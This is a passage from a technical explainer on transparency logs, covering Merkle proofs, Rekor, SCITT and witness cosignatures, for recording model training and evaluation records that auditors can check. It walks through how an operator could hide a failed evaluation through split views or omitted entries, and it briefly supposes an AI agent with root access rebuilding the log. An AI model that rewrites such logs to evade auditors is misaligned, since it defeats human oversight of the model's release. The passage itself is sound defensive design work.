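Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. Once the records under a node are complete, its hash never changes, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild the tree for each new record. N1-4, for example, stays the same however long the log becomes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* shows that storing a record adds just under two permanent hashes on average. For the log of 1,048,576 records, these take up about 67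 megabytes.

A customer may want to see every evaluation in a log without downloading all its entries. An ordinary inclusion proof shows that one evaluation is in the log, but it doesn't show whether there are others. Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. The company flags each evaluation record, and a node receives the flag if either of its children has it. The hashes cover the flags, so the company cannot change them without detection. In the example, record 7 has the flag, and so do N7-8, N5-8 and the root. The company returns record 7 along with the hashes and flags of L8, N5-6 and N1-4. Those three have no flag, so the customer knows that record 7 is the only flagged record.

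If the company logged five other evaluations without flagging them, the search would miss all five. The tree used for certificates also has no such flags, so the company would have to write its own software instead of using the standard tools for checking logs.

### The signed tree head, line by line

Most newer logs publish their heads as a short text file. Its format comes from a specification called *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, which uses "checkpoint" to mean a signed tree head and has nothing to do with saved model weights. For the company's log, with the hashes shortened, the file might contain:

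| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | log.example.com/medicines |
| Size | 8 |
| Root | pX4v…Zt0= |
| (blank) | |
| Signature | — log.example.com/medicines Kd81…9wQ= |

The origin is a unique name for the log. It usually looks like a web address, but readers must not assume that the address works. The size is the number of entries, and the root is R8 written as text. The last line gives the name of the signing key and the signature. Outside parties can add their own signatures (cosignatures) on further lines, and readers ignore any they don't recognise. The specification now recommends signing with ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and so suits records that people may want to check decades later.

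The format also permits extra lines after the root but discourages them, because monitors cannot audit their contents. If a company added "all evaluations passed" there, the signature might cover the claim, but no record in the tree would support it.

None of the first three lines contains a date. Certificate logs sign a timestamp along with the root, but the operator supplies it, so it is only as reliable as the operator's clock and honesty. A head's date is more credible if an outsider recorded when the head arrived.

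### Batches and delays

An operator can sign a new head after every entry, but signing is slow compared with hashing. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. Most log software therefore batches new entries and signs one head per batch. Tessera, transparency.dev's log software, can write more than 10,000 entries per second to an ordinary file system, according to *Tessera v1.0 is here*. At that rate, writing even one record for each of the 20,000 training steps would take about two seconds.

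Batching means that a record has to wait before a signed head covers it. By default, *siglog*, a small open-source log server, closes a batch after 256 entries or two seconds and signs a new head every five seconds. A record might wait about seven seconds. If each of the company's eight steps waited for a signed head to cover the previous record, the delays would total less than a minute per model, which hardly matters in a run that lasts hours.

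Certificate logs can take much longer, so they immediately return a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Laurie and colleagues point out that an entry can stay out of view for twice that period, because the log may take the full period to add the entry and may then serve a head that is one full period old. The promise is evidence against the operator if the operator breaks it, but it doesn't show that the entry is in the tree, so the company's release job should wait for an inclusion proof for record 7.

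Batching can also change the order of entries. *Trillian Tessera*, the documentation for an earlier version of the same software, warns that entries in one batch may receive their numbers in any order. If the pipeline submitted records 7 and 8 together, the release decision could get a lower number than the evaluation it relied on. The hash links between the records would still show the true order, but the pipeline can avoid the problem by waiting for record 7's number before it submits record 8.

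### Serving the tree as files

Older log servers, such as Trillian, an open-source server that Google's TrustFabric team launched in 2016, compute a proof for each request. In a simpler design, the server publishes the hashes as files called tiles, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. The hashing and the proofs stay the same. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains why developers are moving to this design. It spread from a log of software packages for the Go programming language to certificate logs, including those of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates. Let's Encrypt describes its version in *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024).

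C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, from a community project for cryptographic specifications, sets out the format. A full tile has 256 hashes and takes up 8,192 bytes. Tiles at level 0 contain leaves. Each hash at level 1 is the root over one full tile at level 0, each hash at level 2 is the root over one full tile at level 1, and so on. The files leave out the tree's intermediate layers because readers can recompute them. A log of 70,000 entries consists of the following tiles:

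| Level | Full tiles | Hashes in the partial tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 | 112 |
| 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The company's eight leaves fit in a single partial tile of 256 bytes, from which a reader can compute every proof described so far.

A full tile never changes. Let's Encrypt's software package *tiles* (2026) adds a hash to a tile only when the part of the tree below it is complete, so it never has to correct a stored hash. Any web server or cache can therefore keep copies of the files, and readers can use those copies without trusting whoever runs the server or cache, because a wrong hash would not produce the signed root.

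Readers have to download more with tiles than with a bare proof. For an inclusion proof in the log of 1,048,576 records, a reader needs one full tile at level 0, one at level 1, and a partial tile of 16 hashes at level 2. These total 16,896 bytes, compared with 640 for the bare proof. The amount is still trivial, and readers can reuse the upper tiles for other proofs.

Requesting tiles also reveals less about what a reader is checking. Laurie and colleagues note that a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof discloses which website it has contacted. An auditor who asks the company for the proof of record 7 likewise reveals an interest in that record, whereas a request for a tile only narrows it down to 256 records.

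### What the proofs depend on

All these proofs depend on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose the company could produce valid proofs for two versions of record 7, one with 0.71 and one with 0.91, under the same R8. The two calculations would start from different data and end at the same root, so at some step two different inputs must have given the same hash, which is a collision. By the same reasoning, two heads connected by a consistency proof must fix the same records up to the size of the smaller log.

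The company's signatures let an auditor who holds two conflicting tree heads show that the company signed both. If somebody could forge the signatures, the auditor could no longer show this, but changing a record would still change the tree's root hash.

A log cannot switch to another hash function partway through. If its function becomes unsafe, Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze the log and recommend starting a new one and submitting the certificates that are still valid to it. Expired certificates can be left out, but questions about a model may come up long after its training, so the company should enter its old records in the new log while the old hash function is still secure.

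An accidental error can make a log unusable. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found a single wrong bit in a leaf hash of Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert with more than 65 million entries. O'Brien (2021) explained in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that a repair would have required finding data that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) attributes the error to faulty hardware or a cosmic ray and predicts no effect on web users. An auditor with only the hashes could not have distinguished the error from tampering. The company can reduce the risk of such errors by recomputing each new leaf hash from the stored entry before signing the root.

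### Split views and withheld entries

In a split view, the operator signs heads of different trees for different readers, and no consistency proof can connect those heads. If the company gives a regulator the tree with a score of 0.71 and a customer the tree with 0.91, each still receives a valid inclusion proof for its version of record 7. Even if both had saved the same head at size 6, each reader's consistency proof from that head to its new one would pass.

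Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around their checks in this way, and conclude that users have to treat it as a trusted third party unless there is a way to compare what different readers see. Crosby and Wallach instead require clients to pass each new head to auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is honest. If the regulator and the customer hold heads for the same tree size, they only need to compare the roots. If the sizes differ, they ask the company for a consistency proof, which it cannot provide.

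An operator can also refuse to serve entries, which leaves much weaker evidence. The company's log contains only commitments, so the company could keep publishing a valid tree while claiming to have lost record 7 or its salt. The auditor could prove that a seventh entry existed but could not read the score or tell whether the company had deleted the record or suffered a disk failure. Laurie and colleagues advise monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for a long time as misbehaviour by the log. Copies of the tiles on other servers would keep the proofs available if the company shut down its log, but they would not preserve the records.

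## Choosing a log service

Readers can expose a split view by comparing tree heads, so the company has to decide who runs its log and where to publish the heads. It could send its commitments to a public log run by someone else, or run a private log on its own machines, with or without publishing the roots in a public log or on a blockchain. Storage costs hardly affect the choice, because the log needs to hold only hashes. The choice depends more on what outsiders can learn from the log and whether anyone will reject a model whose records are missing from it.

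### How browsers made logging compulsory

For website certificates, browsers do the turning away. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a key belongs to a particular website. If it vouches for the wrong key, an impostor can pass for the real site. MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a page for web developers, dates the system to 2013, after a break-in at the authority DigiNotar and several other failures. Laurie and colleagues describe how a certificate gets into a log:

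1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to one or more logs.
2. Each log checks that the submission leads back to an authority it accepts, which keeps out spam and shows whom to blame.
3. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is its promise to add the entry within the maximum merge delay.
4. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and browsers check them when they connect to the site.

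Anyone can submit a certificate and anyone can read the log, so website owners can look for certificates that they never asked for.

Chrome requires two SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, and the SCTs must come from at least two log operators. According to Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, an authority that skips the logs does not break the rules of Chrome's certificate programme, but Chrome will reject its certificates, so few websites would want them. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025, as Keeler announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025).

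Chrome accepts a log operator's promise to record a certificate and does not wait for an inclusion proof. Requiring promises from two operators means that a single dishonest operator cannot hide a certificate by breaking its promise. Somebody also has to maintain the list of acceptable logs. Google publishes a new list every day, and a copy of Chrome that has not been updated for 70 days stops enforcing the rule.

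Enforcement seems to have mattered more than having the latest standard. Laurie and colleagues published version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency as an experimental specification, and MDN notes that browsers still implement the previous version.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model

Models have no gatekeeper like this. Most people visit websites through one of a few browsers, but they get models from hosting sites, cloud providers and the developers themselves. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could refuse uploads without proof of logging. But its publishers have largely ignored voluntary signing, and they might move elsewhere if the site required logging.

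A customer that runs the weights on its own machines could run the checks there. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* links to the announcement of a tool that checks signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. A hospital group could extend such a check to require inclusion proofs for all eight records before loading the medicines model.

Customers who only query a model over the internet never receive the weights, so they have nothing to compare with record 6. For them, a refusal would have to come from a regulator, an outside assessor or a contract clause. The company's own release job can also hold back a model until every proof has arrived. This check catches accidental omissions, but the company can switch it off.

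Even a strict gatekeeper would achieve less for models than browsers do for certificates. A certificate is useless unless browsers see it, so an authority has to log every certificate it wants to work. But a company can use a failed evaluation without showing it to anyone outside, so it can give a customer the logged evaluation they insist on and still leave worse results out of the log.

### What Rekor stores and what version 2 changed

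Sigstore's signing procedure uses a public log called Rekor. A typical entry contains the hash of the signed data, the signature, and the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. If the evaluation job signs the commitment to record 7, Rekor receives the commitment's hash and the job's certificate, while the record and its salt stay with the company.

Version 2 became generally available in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes the changes:

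| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Trillian servers | Static tiles |
| Entry types | 11 | 2, for signed files and for attestations |
| Time of signing | Rekor signs a timestamp | A separate timestamp service signs it |
| Search | By public key or file hash | None |
| Inclusion proof | Available on request | Returned at upload, for the user to keep |
| Address | One fixed address | A new address for each log, about once a year |

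The timestamp matters because Sigstore's certificates typically last ten minutes. Someone who checks record 7 in 2030 needs evidence that the job signed it during those ten minutes. With version 2, the company has to get that evidence from the timestamp service and store it.

The company must also store the inclusion proof. If it loses the proof but knows the entry's number, Sigstore's software can rebuild the proof from the tiles. If it loses the number too, it has to read through the log to find the entry, because version 2 can't look up entries by hash. Sigstore plans a separate search service whose answers users can verify.

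A pipeline should fetch Rekor's current address from the configuration file that Sigstore distributes. If the address is written into its code, the pipeline will fail when Sigstore freezes that log and opens the next one. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents how a software project called AICR uses the log, AICR's tool may switch back to Rekor version 1 with only a warning if the project's saved configuration is out of date.

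Rekor version 2 groups entries into batches and takes a few seconds to respond. For a pipeline that waits for the log before each step, outages are a bigger problem than this delay. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability for the public Rekor service, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A training run that cannot pause during an outage needs a local queue or its own log.

The strongest reason to prefer version 2 is that it makes monitoring practical. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker can have the hash of a malicious software package logged like any other, so somebody has to look for unexpected entries. AICR's developers wanted to find any signature made under their release identity but not by one of their releases, which would suggest a stolen key or identity. Version 1 could not search by certificate identity,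 so they had to read the whole log, and their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. NVIDIA reports that with tiles a scan is about a hundred times faster and a single process keeps up. The medicines company would need the same kind of scan to discover that somebody had signed a second score of 0.91 under the evaluation job's identity.

### Why version 1 is still the default

In its October announcement, Sigstore expected a "seamless" transition and planned to publish the new log's address to all signing software within a couple of months. It later changed its plans, explaining that the public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future" because version 2 requires changes that break existing client software.

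In July 2026, version 1 was still the default. Moving to signatures that resist quantum computers will also break clients, so by waiting, Sigstore may be able to spare its users one of the two disruptions. The new signatures are much larger. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists one at 3,309 bytes, compared with about 70 bytes for a common current signature.

Version 2 is nevertheless running, and Sigstore's main signing and verification programs support it. It also now lets signing software send the log just a hash instead of a whole attestation. This suits pipeline records because a large attestation, such as one with a hash for every layer of a model, no longer has to leave the company.

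The company must make sure its readers can check the result. NVIDIA found that older releases of Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, cannot read version 2 proofs. Attestations that some older releases write to version 2 also fail in every released version of Sigstore's Go library. If the company can tell its customers which version to install, version 2 is probably the better choice. If it cannot, version 1 will work for more of them, but the company will struggle to monitor its own identity.

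### What a log of hashes gives away

Salted commitments hide the contents of the records, but a public log still shows who signed, when and how often. The certificate in each entry names the person or job that signed. If an engineer signed through a browser login, the entry contains that person's email address, which stays there permanently because the log is append-only.

A competitor that collects every entry under the company's identities can see how often the company trains a model and how long each run takes. If the evaluation job signs six times in a week and the release job never signs, the competitor can guess that a model failed its test. The order of the entries alone reveals some of this. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, warn that even when a log keeps only hashes, comparing it with neighbouring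 storage systems could reveal the order in which somebody built, signed and uploaded files.

Signing with a long-lived key instead of a certificate keeps the job's name out of the entry. But all entries signed with that key are still linked, so once the competitor connects one of them to the company, it can count the rest.

An outside assessor would want to know how many entries a laboratory logged and when, to spot evaluations that the laboratory did not hand over. But the same information could reveal the number and timing of its training runs, which may be among its more valuable secrets. The laboratory therefore has a good reason to run its own log and let only the assessor count the entries.

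### Running a private log and publishing its roots

A company can run a private copy of Rekor or build a simpler log with software such as Tessera. With a private log, the company doesn't have to wait for an outside service and can adopt new signature methods early. Sigstore (2025) expects private operators to be able to try quantum-resistant signatures before the public service does. However, running Rekor version 2 privately requires a timestamp service as well as the log server. When version 2 launched in October 2025, Sigstore was ready to migrate only those private operators who used Google's cloud.

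With a private log, outsiders again have to trust the company as the log's operator. The company can reduce this trust by regularly publishing a hash of the log's tree head. For example, an hourly job could hash the current head, sign the hash and send it to Rekor. This schedule would create 8,760 entries a year, however many models the company trains, and would hide when the runs took place. The job should publish a hash instead of the head itself because the head includes the log's size, which competitors could use to work out how many records the company had added.

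A customer checking record 7 then receives two proofs. One connects the record to the private log's root, and the other shows that Rekor has an entry for the hash of the head containing that root. If an employee later changes 0.71 to 0.91 and rebuilds the private tree, the new head will not match the hash already in Rekor.

An auditor can also ask for the heads behind all the published hashes, with a consistency proof between each head and the next. If the company cannot produce one of these heads, or two of them are inconsistent, the auditor has evidence that something went wrong. Rekor does not make this comparison because it receives only the hashes, which do not show how the heads are related. The auditor must also know in advance which identity publishes the hashes, or the company could keep a second log and publish the hashes of its heads under another identity.

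Publishing once an hour gives the company up to an hour to rewrite new records unnoticed. The release job can easily close this gap for record 7 by waiting until Rekor has accepted a head that covers the evaluation.

### Publishing the roots on a blockchain

The roots can be stored on a blockchain instead of in Rekor. A blockchain is a chain of hashed blocks that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that takes this approach. It records whether each example was used for training or testing, when the pipeline used it and with which version of the model. FG-Trac periodically builds a Merkle tree over the new records and puts only the root on the blockchain, while the records stay in ordinary storage.

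FG-Trac also estimates how training example *j* affected the model's answer to example *i*:

I(j → i) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ(c), i) · ∇ℓ(θ(c), j), summed over selected checkpoints c

θ(c) stands for the weights at checkpoint *c*, and ℓ measures the model's error on one example. Each ∇ℓ is a list of numbers showing how changing each weight would change that error. If the two lists point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on *j* should also have improved the answer to *i*.

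Chen and colleagues tested the system on an image classifier and on a graph model that combines brain scans with personal data to predict autism or ADHD:

| Data | Examples | Seconds per epoch without FG-Trac | Seconds per epoch with FG-Trac | Size of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 60,000 | 9.31 | 9.47 | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE, brain scans | 871 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.1 GB |
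| ADHD-200, brain scans | 582 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.5 GB |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The graph model took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long per epoch, but its epochs were so short that this added less than a second to each. Storage could become a bigger problem. The image records come to about 200 bytes per example per epoch, so one pass over a billion examples would produce roughly 200 gigabytes.

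In every run, the recomputed roots matched those on the blockchain, so the records had not changed since FG-Trac published the roots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not deal with operators who suppress logging before publication. FG-Trac also identifies people by an unsalted SHA-256 hash of their user identifier, so anyone with the records and a list of likely identifiers could work out who those people are.

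These costs come mostly from recording every example, so the company would pay them with any kind of log. The blockchain adds a fee for each root and a wait until the network has settled on the new block. If the company published a root every hour and each transaction cost 50 cents, it would pay only about $4,400 a year. A delay of some minutes would matter only to a release job that had to wait for the block to settle.

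A company that publishes its log's roots to a public blockchain gets a record that does not depend on one organisation staying honest or in business. A private blockchain run entirely on the company's own computers protects readers no better than its own database. Even a public blockchain will accept any root, so if the company submits one that contradicts the last, the network stores both, and readers have to ask for a consistency proof themselves. Witnesses are outside parties that check that the log has only grown before they countersign a new root. A blockchain adds little if the company can find several independent witnesses whom its readers trust, and is more useful if readers would not trust any group of witnesses the company could assemble.

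### A common standard for signed statements

A company that builds its own log also has to choose formats for submissions and proofs, and every outside user needs software that can read them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In June 2026 it published the SCITT architecture, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track.

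In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service, a log with admission rules. If the signature is valid and the statement meets the rules, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that a reader can check offline. The sample receipt in the SCITT architecture has a tree size of 8, a leaf number of 7 (counting from zero) and three hashes, so it would fit record 8 of the medicines model.

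Several features suit pipeline records. The statement can cover a hash instead of the record, and an issuer can register it with more than one service. An outside assessor can register its own evaluation of the same model, even if the result contradicts the company's. The service must also log its admission rules so that auditors can repeat its checks. A rule can take earlier entries into account, so a service could apparently reject a release decision until somebody has registered an evaluation. A service run by an outsider could then act somewhat like the browser if customers refused models without its receipts.

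Birkholz and colleagues also claim that SCITT lets readers confirm that a source has given a complete history of statements about a component. That history can be complete only for registered statements, since the service never receives the others. The architecture requires that all readers see the same log but allows each service to use any data structure that ensures this.

The standard is new, so a company should expect to do some of the integration itself. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes how programs communicate with a service, was still waiting for its final edit in August 2026. SCITT also requires issuers to sign their statements in COSE, an existing general-purpose binary format. The company could keep its in-toto statements as the content but would have to sign them again in COSE.

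### Matching the log to its readers

The medicines company needs to convince customers and a regulator, but would rather not disclose how often it retrains. It could keep a private log, record the log's hash in Rekor every hour, and add witnesses later. A developer of an open model that has nothing to keep private could use Rekor directly and avoid running a server.

| What has to stay secret | Volume | Intended reader | Suitable log |
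|---|---|---|---|
| At most the contents of the records | A few entries per model | Anyone who downloads the model | Rekor |
| Number and timing of runs | Up to thousands of entries a day | One auditor or regulator | Private log, with every head sent to that reader |
| Number and timing of runs | Up to thousands of entries a day | Many customers and regulators, some not yet known | Private log, with hourly hashes in Rekor or witnesses' signatures |
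| Number and timing of runs | Up to thousands of entries a day | Readers who trust neither a log operator nor a group of witnesses | Private log, with hourly hashes on a public blockchain |
| Even the existence of the log | Any | The company's own staff | Private log, with heads kept by a separate team |

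## Having outsiders witness the log

Suppose the company wants an auditor to believe that the medicines model scored 0.91, but the engineers who ran the evaluation remember 0.71. The company keeps two logs under the same name and signing key. Records 1 to 6 are identical in both. Record 7 gives 0.71 in the log the engineers see and 0.91 in the log the auditor sees. Each log has its own record 8, linked to that log's record 7. The company signs a tree head of size 8 for each log.

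As in any split view, every inclusion and consistency proof passes in both logs, even for someone who saved a head at size 6. When the company trains its next model, it adds the new records to both logs, and all later proofs pass too.

This split view hides the false score from the only people who could recognise it. *Witness* (2025), the documentation of an open-source program, describes the same trick in software distribution: users receive a list that includes malware, while the people who check the list see only good builds. The auditor and an engineer could expose the company by comparing tree heads, but they may never meet. A witness makes the comparison for them. It stores the last head it approved for a log and countersigns a new one only if the new tree extends the old one.

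### How a log gets a cosignature

Public witnesses follow the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for requests over the web. Suppose a witness last approved the company's log when it had six records. After the release, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The company sends the old size (6), the three hashes of the consistency proof and the new signed tree head of size 8.
2. The witness looks up the log's name among the logs it serves and checks the company's signature.
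3. It compares the old size with the size it last approved. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it remembers, so the company can try again with the right proof.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the new head has the same size as the old one, the roots must also be the same.
5. It stores the new head.
6. It signs the head together with the current time and returns this cosignature.

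The company adds the cosignature to the head, below its own signature. A reader's software holds the public keys of the witnesses it relies on and rejects any head with too few valid cosignatures. It can do this offline.

If the company now submits the auditor's version, which also has eight records, step 4 fails because the witness has already stored a different root for that size. The witness may keep the rejected request, which, together with the stored head, shows that the company's key signed two different logs.

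Steps 3 to 5 must run as a single operation. Suppose requests for sizes 8 and 9 arrive together and both pass the check against size 6. The witness stores size 9 and answers, then stores size 8 and answers. Its stored head no longer covers the ninth record, so it would approve a different one in its place. A restart can have a similar effect. *Split-Trust*, a guide to running witnesses from the small project coproduct-opensource, warns that the project's default storage loses everything on a restart, after which an operator could submit an old head as if it were the first.

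A new witness has to trust the first head it receives because it has no earlier head to compare it with. If the employee changes the score before the first cosignature, the witness will approve the altered log. The company should therefore register with its witnesses before it logs record 1. In a 2022 exchange on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that publicly logs signatures, Niels pointed out that a single cosignature, without any history, doesn't show whether the log has kept its older entries. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one.

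The cosignature's time also gives the tree head a date from outside the company, which it otherwise lacks. If a witness cosigns at 17:00, the records under that head existed by that time on the witness's clock, whatever dates the company wrote in them.

### How many cosignatures to require

A witness may collude with the company, so readers usually rely on several. Suppose a reader accepts a head only with cosignatures from *k* of *n* known witnesses. Two conflicting heads then need 2*k* cosignatures between them. Since there are only *n* witnesses, the number that must have signed both heads is at least

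2k − n

An honest witness with an intact memory never signs two conflicting heads. If a head needs signatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to get two conflicting heads accepted. Two honest witnesses sign the auditor's version, the other two sign the engineers' version, and the dishonest one signs both. If a head needs signatures from 5 of 7, it takes three dishonest witnesses.

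| Cosignatures required | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |

With a threshold of 3 of 10, the company can send each version of the log to a different group of three honest witnesses without any of them noticing. The last column matters because, if the threshold is too high, a witness that is offline or maliciously refuses to sign can delay every new head.

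Requiring several witnesses only protects against conflicting versions of the log if the witnesses are independent of the operator and of each other. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a public directory of encryption keys whose software requires cosignatures from 2 of 3 witnesses. The witnesses are run by TrustFabric, a team at Google; the VPN company Mullvad; and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation. Geomys also operates the log, so it could cosign two conflicting versions and get the second cosignature for one from Google and for the other from Mullvad, without either of them doing anything wrong. This is acceptable in a demonstration, but the medicines company should leave its own witness out of the count. If the directory required both outside witnesses and ignored Geomys, both would have to collude to support conflicting versions, although the log would stall whenever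 either was offline.

Several machines under one operator count as one witness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which TrustFabric designed and placed with custodians around the world. The post acknowledges that all 15 rely on TrustFabric's reputation. The policy format that Valsorda uses can accept a cosignature from any one of an operator's machines and count it once.

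### Readers and monitors need the same witnesses

A monitor checks a log for wrong entries, so it protects customers only if it sees the same log as they do. If customers require *k* cosignatures and the monitor requires *m* from the same *n* witnesses, at least *k* + *m* − *n* witnesses must have approved both the customers' view and the monitor's. In Valsorda's example, customers accept 3 of 10 cosignatures, so the monitor needs 8 of 10 to ensure that at least one witness approved both.

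Niels explained that if the two sides rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator could show the two groups completely different trees without anyone noticing. He suggested making this harder by keeping a witness anonymous until the log has committed to a head. In the current protocol, the operator chooses which witnesses to send its heads to, so it knows which witness will receive which version.

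Monitors may need more cosignatures than customers do, but a company whose customers need three has no reason to collect eight. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still marks the mechanism for giving monitors more cosignatures as "TBD". Until that is settled, it is simplest for the company to publish one list of witnesses and one majority threshold for everyone.

The operator can also hide new records from a monitor by showing it only an old head. A regulator who receives only the head of size 6 will never look for record 7. Cosignatures are timestamped, so the regulator's software can reject a head whose cosignatures are more than, say, two days old. Valsorda left this check out of the first version of the keyserver and later added it in about 15 lines. The check requires the log to collect fresh cosignatures even when it has no new entries, which the keyserver does once a day. A customer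 who only wants to confirm that record 7 was logged can use an old head, since the inclusion proof doesn't expire.

### What a witness does not check

A witness receives sizes, hashes and a signature, but does not read the entries. Even if it read those in the company's log, it would find only salted commitments. All the witnesses would have cosigned the log if the evaluation job had logged 0.91 from the start, or if the company had left out five bad evaluations. Transparency.dev likewise explains that a witness cannot tell whether logged device firmware is legitimate, and leaves that check to monitors who know the field.

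The cosignature also covers text that the witness has not assessed. If the company adds the line "all evaluations passed" below the root, the witness signs that line too, but it vouches only for the log's append-only growth. A newer version of the specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, lets a cosigner make additional statements about a head. Readers who know what those statements mean can rely on them. An evaluator could in principle use this to declare that it had also read the new records, which ordinary witnesses do not claim.

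### The public witnesses, and whether Rekor has any

The volunteer-run Witness Network maintains open lists of logs, and participating witnesses automatically load new entries from them. To register a log, Valsorda submitted three lines with its key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day and a contact address. Each witness stores little because it needs only the latest head of each log. Many witnesses can run OmniWitness, a ready-made program from TrustFabric. Transparency.dev's *The GCP OmniWitness* describes it as a single executable that can follow all known logs in the common format.

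Witness software is more mature than the witness services. TrustFabric offers a development witness, which it may reset or withdraw without notice. It also runs staging witnesses on a best-effort basis, which it intends to keep stable, and is still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* tells users to expect bugs, and its uptime monitoring does not alert anyone by phone. The network operator IPng runs testing and staging witnesses, also on a best-effort basis, and has no launch date for its production witness. But IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* promises support until December 2029 and reports load tests with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. The medicines company would submit one head an hour, or 24 requests a day, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem. It can start with these witnesses now, but it should arrange firmer commitments before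 it makes any release depend on them.

According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric's staging witnesses already return the quantum-resistant signatures that the specification for tree heads recommends.

It is less clear whether Rekor, Sigstore's public log, has built-in witnessing. When version 2 became generally available in October 2025, Sigstore said that it would add this "soon". NVIDIA lists integrated witnessing among version 2's properties, but this describes the design and does not establish that the public log returns cosigned heads. A later Sigstore post on why version 1 remains the default names several advantages of version 2 but does not mention witnesses. Transparency.dev includes Sigstore among the logs that the early OmniWitness network followed, so outsiders have checked the log separately. Readers benefit from those checks only if they obtain the cosigned heads and verify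 them.

The company can check whether Rekor's log is witnessed by looking at the head in a new Rekor proof for signatures from witnesses it recognises. Without those signatures, the company's hourly hashes in Rekor are still useful, but readers have to trust Sigstore not to show different people different logs. To deceive readers this way, the company would probably need help from Sigstore or from someone who had taken over Sigstore's log and key.

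### Who could witness a laboratory's private log

A private log can use public witnesses, but this reveals that the log exists, because the lists of witnessed logs are public. Geomys also publishes the size it has observed for each log, from which a competitor could work out how many records a company adds and when. A company that wants to hide this has to make private arrangements with witnesses or disguise the log's size.

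Padding can hide how many real entries the company adds each hour. The company could add exactly 64 entries every hour and fill the unused places with dummy commitments. This would create 560,640 entries a year, or about 18 megabytes of hashes. The company must be able to open every dummy for an assessor, because otherwise it could pass off an unwelcome evaluation as padding.

An outside evaluator is a natural choice of witness. It already sees many of the laboratory's records, so it learns little new from the heads, and it can also act as a monitor by comparing the logged entries with the runs it has been given. But an evaluator relies on the laboratory for continued access, which may make it reluctant to announce that it has refused a cosignature.

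A cloud provider could serve as the witness, since it is used to running services around the clock and already knows when the laboratory rents its processors. But if the laboratory's log runs on the same provider's machines, one intruder might reach both the log and the witness. The provider may also have money invested in the laboratory.

A regulator acting as a witness could attach legal consequences to a failed check. It would learn roughly how often the laboratory trains and tests its models, which it may be entitled to know. Few regulators are likely to have run such a service, but running one is not very demanding. Transparency.dev describes an option in which the witness connects through a relay, so the regulator's server does not have to be open to the internet.

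A competitor has the least reason of any witness to help the laboratory hide something. It also has the most to gain from learning the log's size and timing, so it should see only padded heads. Because it might withhold its cosignature to delay a release, the cosignature threshold must be reachable without it.

If the witnesses are two evaluators, a cloud provider, a regulator and a competitor, and each log head needs signatures from four of the five, the laboratory would need three witnesses to collude to present a split view. No single witness could block a release. The witnesses must run on machines that the laboratory does not control. An AI agent with root access to the laboratory's systems could still rebuild the log and sign a new head, but it could not erase the witnesses' records of the old one.

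### Rules for a log that the company runs itself

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a design for a producer that keeps its records private and sends only signed tree heads to outsiders. The paper is one person's draft, submitted to the IETF in August 2026, and expires in March 2027 unless it is updated. Each head contains the log's size and root data, the same details for the previous head, and the time of issue, and can also include the longest permitted interval between heads. The medicines company's head might give a size of 8, a previous size of 6 and a maximum interval of 3,600 seconds.

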